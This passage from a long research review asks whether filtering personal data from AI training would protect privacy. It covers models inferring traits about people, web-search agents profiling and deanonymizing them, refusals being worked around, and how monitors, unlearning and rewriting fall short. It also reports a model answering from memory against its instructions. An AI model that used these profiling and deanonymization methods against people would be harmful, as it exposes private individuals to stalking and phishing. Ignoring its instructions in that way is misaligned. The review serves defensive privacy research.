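The filter would also have to catch nearly every copy of a username. Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps most when a model has learned only a little about a writer. On a small group of such Reddit accounts, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. If a few posts slipped through the filter, a model might therefore recall information from them with longer reasoning, even if it couldn't in a quick answer.

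An investigator can also trace a person through their friends. In The Argument, Piper describes testing Claude on messages from a friend who had written little online. The model did not name the friend, but it guessed two other members of the same chat group, including Piper. Writers pick up habits from the people around them, so a wrong name can still lead an investigator to the writer's social circle. Filtering would not prevent this if the friends the model knows are public writers.

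### Answering from a name instead of the text

A model can also use memorized information in an inference when the text includes the person's name. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, studied this with 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. They wrote short passages about ordinary people and gave those people the famous names. Some passages contradicted the famous person's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no relevant facts, such as one about someone who had joined a community choir. Three models then had to label the person's occupation, age group and country using only the text, or answer that these could not be determined.

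When the text contradicted what the models had learned, none of them answered from memory. When the text gave no information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not tell, but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes answered from memory. It gave the remembered occupation for 17.0% of the famous names, the age group for 14.9% and the country for 6.8%, compared with 0% for invented names in the same passages. Of these unsupported answers, 98.6% were true of the famous person.

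Those percentages probably understate how much memory could add to a real profile. The instructions told the models not to use outside knowledge, but a profiler would want them to. When Wang and Song offered a bonus for specific answers, the figure for occupation rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. In a separate test, all three models recognised at least 92% of the famous names, so even the two that kept to the text had facts about these people to draw on.

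Replacing the name in the passage with a placeholder eliminated the effect. This changed the prompt, not the training data, but a model that had never learned the facts could not have added them either. The effect was also strongest for people with lasting fame. For occupation, it was 30.7 percentage points for those who had attracted steady attention over the year and 7.3 points for those whose page views had peaked in a single month. It was zero for the few famous people the model did not recognise.

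Filtering would therefore remove this kind of help mainly for people well known enough for a model to have memorized facts about them, and the filter would let most of their biographies through by design. Filtering could still matter for someone between famous and obscure, such as a local councillor or a woman at the centre of a viral story. A model probably has no memorized facts to add about Dorota, and if the profiler has only marshwren's posts, the text contains no real name to prompt recall of such facts.

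### What biographies teach about people in general

Finally, a model may learn from text about individuals which traits tend to go together. From thousands of biographies, it might learn how old people usually are when they finish medical training, or which first names were popular in the 1980s. Removing the biographies could then make the model worse at profiling people who never appeared in them.

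In a small example from Wang and Song's results, all three models sometimes assigned a gender from a name alone, even though the passage gave no clue and they had instructions not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this for about 17% of the invented names and Gemini 3.8 Flash for about 10%. The models could not have memorized facts about people who do not exist, so they must have learned which names usually belong to men and which to women.

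A filter that replaced every name with a placeholder would remove much of the text that teaches this pattern. Realistic pseudonyms would preserve it, as long as women's names were replaced with other women's names. But a model can learn the same pattern from a list of popular baby names, which contains no personal information. It could also learn what share of physiotherapists are women from thousands of biographies or from a single page of workforce statistics.

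Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which looks for text containing knowledge of a subject, could miss text that improves an ability without containing any obvious knowledge of it. It is therefore hard to rule out that biographies contribute to attribute inference. Testing how much they contribute would require a filter that deletes whole life stories, because a story with only the name masked would still teach a model how jobs, places and ages go together.

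## What can a model with web search find out about a person?

Given a name and an employer, a model with web search can gather dozens of facts about someone for a few dollars, and most of them will be correct. Given anonymous text, it can sometimes name the writer, although success ranged from 3% of interviews in one test to 67% of forum accounts in another. Filtering the pretraining data would do little to stop a model from gathering facts about a named person, because it reads them on live web pages. Filtering could matter more for identifying anonymous writers, since a model sometimes guesses a name from memory and then searches to confirm it.

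A model with web search repeatedly writes a query, reads the pages that a search program returns, and decides what to look for next. Developers call such a model an agent. An agent needs skill at searching and reading more than it needs stored facts, and removing names from the training text did not seem to weaken that skill in Cohen and colleagues' tests.

### Starting from a name

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o an ordinary search tool and had it look up 30 computer scientists. It returned about eight facts per person. They also built an agent, IcebergExplorer, that keeps a list of what it has found and uses each new fact to guide further searches. They gave it the names and affiliations of the same people and checked every fact by hand.

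| Who searched | Facts per person | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarize their results as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. In this test, only GPT-4o was both that accurate and that fast, and it refused 30% of the requests. The cost estimate is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes.

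The agent's main advantage was the number of facts it found. GPT-4o with ordinary search and extra reasoning was just as accurate but found only nine. The human experts made no mistakes, whereas a 96-fact profile that is 93% correct contains about seven errors.

In a second test, 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations checked what the agent had found about them. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This check is better than the first because the volunteers knew the truth about themselves. But half of the study's main participants were scholars, and Chen and colleagues think the exposure they measured may be an upper limit.

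For one volunteer, the agent combined posts about cafés near a workplace in one city with regular weekend posts from another. From these, it inferred the person's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of income, none of which appeared on any single page. The volunteer confirmed all three. Dorota Pell's pursuer wants the same kind of information, and the hospital's staff page supplies the name and employer the agent needs to start.

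An earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), looked at what someone might do with such a profile. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and asked each for an affiliation and a field of work. The participants thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails, but the researchers sent them phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link, and told them so afterwards.

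An agent using GPT-4o first searched the web for each of the 51 people in the two groups that received AI-written emails and wrote a profile of them, usually from two to five sources. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles correct and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. The participants did not check the profiles. When the researchers compiled four profiles by hand, each took about 23 minutes.

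In a study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of the people who received fully automated emails clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who received ordinary spam. In another group, 54% also clicked after human experts sent everyone the same invitation to join a research project. The study therefore showed that a model can profile people cheaply, but not that individual profiles made the emails more effective. The generic invitation suited the participants, who were students, and the researchers expect it would do worse with a larger and more varied group.

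### Starting from anonymous text

Someone who has only marshwren's posts must first find out who wrote them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. To have known answers to check against, they chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an agent with web search.

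The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, a coverage of 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so its precision was 90% (226 of 251). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers describe the agent only in outline and have not released it, to limit misuse.

Two smaller tests on Reddit gave lower figures. The agent named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 who had asked for comments on their CVs, with 90% precision. Many people in the second group wrote about software jobs without mentioning an employer or project that would set them apart.

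These users had all revealed their identities somewhere, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News accounts were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. Real anonymized text is a harder test. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Researchers in four studies have since tried to identify the interviewees.

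In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the scientists had mentioned published work. Li used a model with web search to look for that work, and the model matched six of the 24 interviews to particular publications. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the speaker. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li reported the problem to Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

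In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also confirmed six identities among the scientists. In one case, the agent found that an interviewee had described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as a public profile. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the 125 interviews and judged that it had named nine people correctly and two wrongly. None of these researchers had a list of the true identities, so they compared each interview with public records by hand.

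Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for all 1,250 people and accepted 43 matches (3.4%). They generally accepted a match only if at least three of four separate runs named the same person. A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that all 43 matches are right. Still, the 3.4% is the most useful of these figures for judging the risk to ordinary people, because the researchers did not first select interviews that looked identifiable. It is about a twentieth of the rate on Hacker News.

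Other kinds of text can also reveal a person's identity. Ko and colleagues used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and confirmed the identities of 10 people. They also tested 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group with at most 12 possible users, and the agent named one member. These results show that such identification is possible, but they are little guide to how often it would succeed because of how the material was chosen.

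### Matching accounts at scale

Web search makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also ran tests without web search, in which the model had to find a person's account in a fixed collection. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker who knows Dorota's name and wants to find her forum account faces a similar task.

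In their method, a model condenses each account into a short description, and software shortlists the accounts with the most similar descriptions. A model then chooses one candidate or none and gives a confidence score. An attacker can accept only high scores, which matches fewer accounts but makes a larger share of the matches correct.

The baseline was a well-known 2008 method for matching anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews, adapted to compare attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

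| Method | Coverage at 90% precision | Coverage at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similar descriptions only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With a model choosing, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With a model choosing, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The gap between 45.1% and 0.1% is partly due to the task, since the older method was designed for film ratings, not facts drawn from prose. Ko and colleagues compared the two approaches on the original Netflix data. They gave GPT-5 two slightly altered ratings by one user and asked it to find that user among 1,000. It succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method, depending on its settings, and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. The models' biggest advantage is therefore that they can work directly from ordinary writing, without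 anyone first putting the facts into a table.

The more a person writes, the more exposed they are. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the model had to match users of a large Reddit film forum to their posts in smaller ones. At 90% precision, it correctly matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

People are only somewhat harder to identify in a larger collection of accounts. On the LinkedIn task, coverage at 90% precision fell from 68.3% among 1,000 accounts to 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% among a million, although nobody has tested the method on a collection that large.

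### When most people have no match

Everyone in those tests had an account to find. In practice, many people on a list of hospital staff will never have posted on the forum that an attacker is searching, and each of them is a chance for a false match. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as follows:

precision = (m × right) ÷ (m × right + m × wrong + (1 − m) × false)

Here m is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, "right" is the share the attack matches correctly and "wrong" is the share it matches to somebody else. Among people with no match, "false" is the share the attack matches anyway.

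Suppose an attack has a right rate of 45%, a wrong rate of 1% and a false rate of 1%, and someone runs it on 10,000 people.

| People with a match | Correct matches | Wrong matches for people who have one | False matches for people who have none | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 0 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| 100 | 45 | 1 | 99 | 31% |

In the last row, the attack is as good as before at finding people who have accounts, but more than two thirds of its answers are wrong. A government that used it to search a whole population for the owners of a few critical accounts would mostly accuse innocent people.

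An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit accounts in two and calculated that an attack could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the people with a match, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. This estimate is probably too optimistic. By their formula, to reach that precision the attack must return false matches for only about one in a million people without a true match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

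The formula also shows why a targeted search is more dangerous than a random one. Someone who has heard Dorota mention the parenting forum knows she probably has an account there, so m is close to 1 for that search.

### Does the model remember or discover?

A filter could prevent some of these identifications if the models had memorized information about the people identified. However, Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training sets include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn, in which case a model would have been trained on only one side of the match. They also argue that memorization alone cannot explain their results, because more reasoning improved them. On the film forums, high reasoning effort raised coverage at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%.

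Neither point settles the question. On the LinkedIn task, extra reasoning helped only at the strictest levels of precision. Reasoning can also help a model remember, as Desai and colleagues found for writers the model had learned only a little about. Lermen and colleagues did not separate the two causes, and they note that developers' secrecy about training data makes this difficult. They add that memorization would not make the threat less serious, because content from so many platforms ends up in training data. The threat is just as serious for the victim either way, but filtering can only reduce the part that depends on memory.

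In some tests, models could rely little on what they had memorized in training. Without search, GPT-4o and three other models returned no correct facts about Chen and colleagues' 30 computer scientists, and only 6.67% of what Gemini 2.5 Pro returned was correct, so nearly everything the agent found must have come from the web. Ko and colleagues also created pairs of small data tables with exactly one person in common. The people were fictional, so no filter could have removed them from the training data. When asked for an ordinary analysis of the data, Claude 4.5 still picked out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%.

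Wen and Li designed a test to measure both causes directly. They collected public information about 822 people who had taken questions from the public on a Reddit forum. They then had a model invent an interview with each person about using AI at work, and removed names and other direct identifiers. They tested 15 set-ups of various models, most with search, and blocked search results from the forum.

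With search, the five best set-ups named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Without it, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still named 15% to 28% from the interview alone.

Wen and Li also counted a search as corroboration if the model put the right name in a query before any search result had shown it, and as discovery if the name appeared in the results first. They then ran the same interviews again without search.

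| Model | Corroborated, share of all interviews | Still right without search | Discovered, share of all interviews | Still right without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.4% | 81% | 19.1% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20.9% | 80% | 20.8% | 18% |

In the second run, the models could usually repeat a corroborated name from memory but seldom a discovered one, which supports the distinction. Nearly half of Kimi K3's correct answers were names it had guessed first. If a filter had erased everything the model knew about these people, the model would probably have lost many of those answers, though it might have recovered some by searching. Other models relied less on memory. GPT-5.6 Terra at high reasoning effort and two Gemini models discovered names three to five times as often as they corroborated them.

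This is the best evidence so far that filtering could hinder even a model with a search tool. But the people in the test included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers, 101 company founders or chief executives and 74 professors. Developers want to keep the biographies of many of these people, so a filter would probably leave much of that knowledge in place. A model has probably not memorized anything about someone like Dorota, so it would have no first guess for filtering to prevent.

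### Who is hard to find?

Search can find only what is online. In Wen and Li's test, the models gave the right name 91.2% of the time once it had appeared in a search result, but even the best set-up found the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. Most failures therefore happened because the search never reached a page about the person, rather than because the model failed to recognise them.

A well-known person can still be hard to identify. The average set-up identified 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors, counting only high-confidence answers. A professor's field, university and publications together often point to one person, while a film credit only narrows the search to the film's cast. The invented interviews also included fewer of the actors' personal details, because acting credits rarely come up in a conversation about AI at work.

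All of these figures probably overstate the risk to most people. Wen and Li's subjects had volunteered information about themselves, and a model invented their interviews from their web pages, so the interviews may match those pages more closely than real conversation would. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones, but this shows only that the invented ones sounded natural. In the tests by Heiding and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the agent started with the person's affiliation, which makes it much easier to distinguish people who share a name.

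When the model fails to identify the right person, it may name someone else. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of cases. An attacker can avoid many of these mistakes by ignoring answers that the model marks as uncertain. For the six strongest set-ups, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker who is angry or in a hurry may not take this step.

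Refusals protected people inconsistently. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of Chen and colleagues' requests, perhaps because it had no information to give, but with search and reasoning it refused none. Google's more elaborate research tool refused every request. The models that Heiding and colleagues used never refused to gather information about a target. In Lermen and colleagues' test, the agent refused or gave no name for 22 of the 33 scientists' interviews.

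Wen and Li also tried instructing the models not to identify anyone. Across 12 set-ups and a sample of 143 interviews, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found the right one during its search, and many of these responses still described the person in detail. Anyone running an open-weight model could leave the instruction out. Companies can monitor their hosted models for attempts to identify people, but a request to summarise some posts or look up a publication often looks harmless.

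Dorota's best protection is that so little about her is online. An agent that starts from her name would find her home address only if a data broker or public register had listed it. If a broker later adds her address, the agent could find it, no matter what the developer removed from the model's training data.

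## How does filtering compare with other safeguards?

Filtering is one of the few safeguards that keep working after a developer publishes a model's weights, but it acts almost entirely on recall. Unlearning and differentially private training also act on recall, but attackers can often recover what a model has unlearned, and private training makes a model considerably less capable. Filtering avoids both problems. Safeguards against inference and search have to work on the developer's servers or in the posts themselves.

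### Removing a detail after training

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data, which makes it useful for problems discovered after training. If Dorota Pell discovers that a model recites her home address, a better filter cannot help her until the developer trains a new model. Most unlearning methods train the existing model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted detail, and often include ordinary text in that training to limit damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

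Unlearning can work very well, judged by what the model outputs. In *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 500 samples of personal details in small Pythia models. To remove them without using the original samples, they generated similar details from the model's own predictions and unlearned those. In one experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, exact reproduction fell from 21.4% to zero, while accuracy on a language test fell only from 79.9% to 77.1%.

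However, a model can stop giving an answer and still store it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They applied five unlearning methods to some of these details and then examined the probabilities behind the models' answers. In the most striking case, a model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcode information that unlearning was supposed to remove. That test covered only five people, and the score counts correct characters, so the exact percentage means little.

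Another method taught the model to reply that it didn't know. The model's error score for birth years was 82% when the researchers asked it directly and 3% when they looked at its output probabilities. One method resisted extraction better, but a wider search still recovered postcodes more accurately than random guessing.

Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the same data without the target details, as a perfect filter would leave it. The same attack gained nothing from this model beyond chance variation. This contrast favours filtering, although all the details entered the models through fine-tuning, and recovery rates may differ for details learned in pretraining.

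### When an older copy survives

Developers can avoid hidden traces by retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data, which researchers call exact unlearning. This is very expensive, and Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's details can expose other people's. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that anyone who has both the old and the new model can compare them for clues to what the developer removed.

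They fine-tuned models on a full dataset (the old version), then fresh copies on the same data minus a tenth of it (the new version). They then used the first half of each removed passage to try to extract the rest. On one benchmark with Phi-1.5, a small model, the attack completed 0.4% of the passages exactly using only the new version, 10.1% using only the old version, and 22.4% using both. For Llama 2, using both versions instead of only the old one raised the rate less, from 38.4% to 43.8%. The gain was generally smaller when the old version had memorized more.

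This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Filtering before the first release avoids the problem, because no unfiltered version has been released. A developer that publishes an unfiltered model and later replaces it with a filtered one could recreate the problem, although successive models usually differ in so many other ways that comparing them would be harder.

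### Forgetting a person

A request to forget Dorota covers more than one fact. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in models that read both images and text. They trained the models on 60 invented people, each with 24 images and a set of written facts, and then used unlearning methods to try to remove five of those people. The table shows how often the models still revealed each kind of fact by at least one route, averaged over 15 runs with one family of methods.

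| Fact about a "forgotten" person | Still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Gender | 100% |
| Medication | 98.7% |
| Nationality | 82.7% |
| Date of birth | 41.3% |
| Address | 32.0% |
| ID number | 30.7% |

The facts that survived most often were those that many people shared. For example, 41 of the 60 people took no medication, so "none" was usually the right answer. Such values also kept appearing in the profiles the models were supposed to retain, so some of the apparent survival may be guessing. The ID numbers were unique and could not be guessed, so the models had clearly kept nearly a third of those. The pattern is still somewhat reassuring about stalking, because a shared fact such as nationality is less dangerous than an address.

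The direction of the question also mattered. After one method, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the right fact for a person in 4% of the cases it had previously known, but gave the right person for a fact in 60%. A model could stop naming Dorota's village but still name her when asked which physiotherapist lives there. A filter that masks her name on every page prevents the model from learning the link in either direction.

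### Overwriting a detail

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* describes a way to replace a personal detail instead of suppressing it. When someone asks for protection, the developer fine-tunes the model on about ten statements that give the person an invented birthday, email address or home address. The researchers checked that the invented addresses did not exist, so that the model would not direct anyone to a stranger's home.

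In tests of Whiteout on six open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini, no model revealed a protected detail, even when the researchers reworded the question or described the person without naming them. Ten kinds of attack on three of the models, including several that require the weights, also failed. Unlike the methods that Hu and colleagues tested, Whiteout left no sign of the real details in the models' probabilities. Protecting 500 birthdays barely changed scores on general tests. On GPT-4o-mini, protecting one detail and checking the result cost about $0.14.

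The researchers also compared Whiteout with two unlearning methods and with training the model to refuse. All three gave full protection but badly damaged the models. Llama 3.2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 0.71 to between 0.02 and 0.53, while Whiteout left it unchanged. The comparison favours Whiteout because the researchers ran the other methods without the ordinary text that developers can add to limit such damage. The team that designed Whiteout also ran the attacks on it, and outsiders may find weaknesses that the team missed.

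Whiteout protects only people who know that a model has their details and are willing to give the developer the real ones. It covers three types of detail. The researchers assume that the detail is no longer online, since a model with a search tool could otherwise look it up. The technique can also be used to spread falsehoods. Five samples were enough to make two open-weight models place the White House in Salt Lake City. Filtering doesn't depend on requests, so it protects people who don't know they are in the training data. Whiteout could then handle the details that the filter missed.

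### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. If a developer trained the model twice, once with the record and once without it, the chance of any particular result would be almost the same. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in symbols is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

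D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one record, M is the training process, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. To provide this guarantee, the training program limits how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment. The guarantee applies to the weights themselves, so it still holds if they are published.

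Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy when it was released. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2, which means that adding or removing one record can make any result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely, apart from the δ allowance. A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly one long web page.

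That protects a record but not necessarily a person, because information about Dorota is spread over many pages. For someone with k records, the limit weakens to:

e^(k × ε)

With an ε of 2, the limit is about 403 for three records and about 485 million for ten, which is too high to be a guarantee in practice. The δ allowance also grows. Even repeated copies of the same page count as separate records under VaultGemma's guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and a model may leak far less, but the guarantee is weakest for people whose details appear on many pages, who are already the most exposed.

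In practice, VaultGemma seems to have memorized very little. Sinha and colleagues prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorized some text. The privacy protection reduced its performance, which is clear from comparing its scores with those of a conventionally trained model of the same size and of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

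| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data, so private training does not account for the whole gap. Still, VaultGemma was worse at both common sense and recall. The small models that Cohen and colleagues trained without names got worse at recall but showed no measurable loss of common sense.

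Private training can also make a model's output less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original training data, then had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims in the model's articles were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The drop at an ε of 16 was small enough to be chance. They also compared VaultGemma, which was pretrained privately, with other models and found a larger loss of accuracy.

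They also found that a privately trained model learned a fact only after it recurred several times. This is roughly what a privacy advocate would want, because facts about private people tend to be rare. However, the models often invented something instead of leaving the fact out. A privately trained model might be less likely to give Dorota's real address but more likely to give somebody else's.

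### A side-by-side test

In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on the same data. They generated 5,000 artificial medical records for fine-tuning and added 100 more, each containing a made-up medicine name as a secret. Some of these 100 appeared once and others up to 64 times. They then measured how readily two open-weight models predicted the secret names.

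Masking personal details with OpenAI's Privacy Filter gave little protection, because medicines are not identifiers and the filter leaves them in the text. Goldfish loss preserved the models' skill with medical records but protected privacy poorly. Differentially private fine-tuning led to much less leakage, even for records with 64 copies in the training data, but it made the models substantially worse at working with medical records.

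The best balance came from having another model rewrite every record and replace rare details with plausible fictional ones. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, this still worked with 64 copies of each record. Rewriting is a more thorough kind of filtering, and it suits a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on a few thousand records. Rewriting pretraining data would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the rates Tyagi and colleagues reported.

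The test may understate how well ordinary filtering protects against profiling. It counted a secret as leaked if the model had learned to predict the medicine's name, even if the model couldn't connect it with the patient's name, which the filter was supposed to mask.

### Refusals, output filters and monitoring

Training a hosted model to refuse takes few resources and stops many direct requests. GPT-4o-mini withheld home addresses, for example, so the Whiteout tests had to use the published addresses of landmarks. But carefully worded prompts can get around refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

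An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Unlike a pretraining filter, it can block a home address that the model has just found on the web. But it has the same difficulty telling a private phone number from a restaurant's, and it may not flag a sentence saying that marshwren probably works at a hospital. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the output filter out.

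It is harder for a model to refuse to infer personal information than to refuse to recall it. Yan and colleagues point out that prompts for attribute inference look harmless and don't trigger the safeguards that stop requests for things like bomb-making instructions. A misuser can also split the task into separate requests. They might ask for a summary of a forum user's posts, then for information about floods in northern England, then for a list of a hospital's physiotherapists. Journalists, recruiters and worried relatives make such requests for good reasons, and none of these requests reveals that someone is trying to identify marshwren.

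A developer would have to connect requests across conversations, and perhaps across accounts, to notice a pattern of profiling. The developer could not see steps the misuser took with another company's model or on a home computer. Because profiling is presumably rare among ordinary requests, even an accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is part of a profiling attempt, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 90 real cases and about 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

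Monitoring works better when the behaviour is conspicuous, as when one account processes thousands of profiles. It can also uncover organised campaigns, as OpenAI's reports on banned accounts show. But closer monitoring reduces users' privacy, since the developer has to examine more of what they write.

### Changing the posts

Pseudonymous writers can protect themselves by removing clues before they post. Yan and colleagues built a tool that does this in two steps. It first identifies the words that most influence a model's guess about the writer and has a model explain how it would infer each attribute. Another model then rewrites the text to disrupt that reasoning.

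On the artificial comments in SynthPAI, rewriting by GPT-4o reduced GPT-4o's own accuracy at inferring attributes from 70.6% to 33.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.5% to 34.7%. The effect varied greatly by attribute. These figures are for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters:

| Attribute | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 73.6% | 6.9% |
| Place of birth | 83.8% | 15.0% |
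| Occupation | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| Relationship status | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| Age | 36.4% | 23.6% |
| Income | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Gender | 79.3% | 52.8% |

Rewriting protected location most, which is the detail a stalker most needs. Accuracy at guessing gender after rewriting is close to chance, so the defence may be better than it looks. The rewritten text also kept most of its quality, scoring 86.7% when a model judged its meaning and readability.

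Yan and colleagues also report accuracy below 5% for several open-weight models, but to achieve this they had to add a string of text to the end of each post that made the models refuse to answer. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could not tailor it to GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker who noticed the string could also delete it before giving the post to a model.

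Rewriting is the only measure here that directly weakens inference, and it works whatever model the attacker uses. But Marshwren would have to rewrite every post, including those that look harmless, and copies of her older posts might survive in archives. Specific details also account for much of a support forum's usefulness, so a parent asking for advice about a divorce may not want to blur them.

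Websites can make posts harder to collect in bulk by limiting how many pages a visitor loads, requiring a login or letting users hide their posting history. These measures mainly hinder mass matching, which needs a large collection to search. Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 forum accounts, which would take almost two and a half years to collect at 100 pages a day and one page per account. A determined collector could use many accounts to collect faster, and the limit would barely slow down somebody who only wants to read marshwren's posts.

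### Where filtering has the advantage

Filtering is most valuable when someone runs an open-weight model offline, because monitoring and refusals then offer little or no protection and search cannot supply missing facts. Unlearning is risky in this setting because an attacker can inspect the weights or find a copy from before the unlearning. Differentially private training is safer, but the model loses much more of its general ability. A fact database outside the model offers control only while the developer keeps it private.

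Filtered knowledge can also be hard to restore to a model, as O'Brien and colleagues found with dangerous biological knowledge. Someone could still fine-tune the model on facts about Dorota, but they would need to have those facts already.

The safeguards are stronger in combination. VaultGemma's developers used private training and also filtered certain personal information from the training data. The privacy guarantee of private training is weakest for people who appear on many pages. Filtering reduces the number of those pages, and private training limits what the model learns from the few that the filter misses. A company that hosts its model might instead combine filtering with refusals and an output filter for personal details that the model finds by searching. Surprise Masking could supplement a conventional filter by catching passwords and similar secrets.

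| Safeguard | Route it mainly blocks | Main cost | Does it survive public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Recall | Some lost knowledge; missed details | Yes |
| Unlearning | Recall | Possible damage to the model | Often not; attackers can recover details |
| Whiteout | Recall of three types of detail | A request for each detail; false answers | Yes in its designers' tests, but not in older copies |
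| Differentially private training | Recall of rare records | Large loss of ability | Yes |
| Refusals | Blunt requests by any route | Some refused legitimate requests | No |
| Output filters | Recall and search | Blocked harmless answers | No |
| Provider monitoring | Conspicuous or large-scale profiling | False alarms; less privacy for users | No |
| Rewriting posts | Inference, and search based on posts | Effort; less specific posts | Yes |
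| Platform limits | Bulk collection for inference and matching | Inconvenience for legitimate users | Yes |
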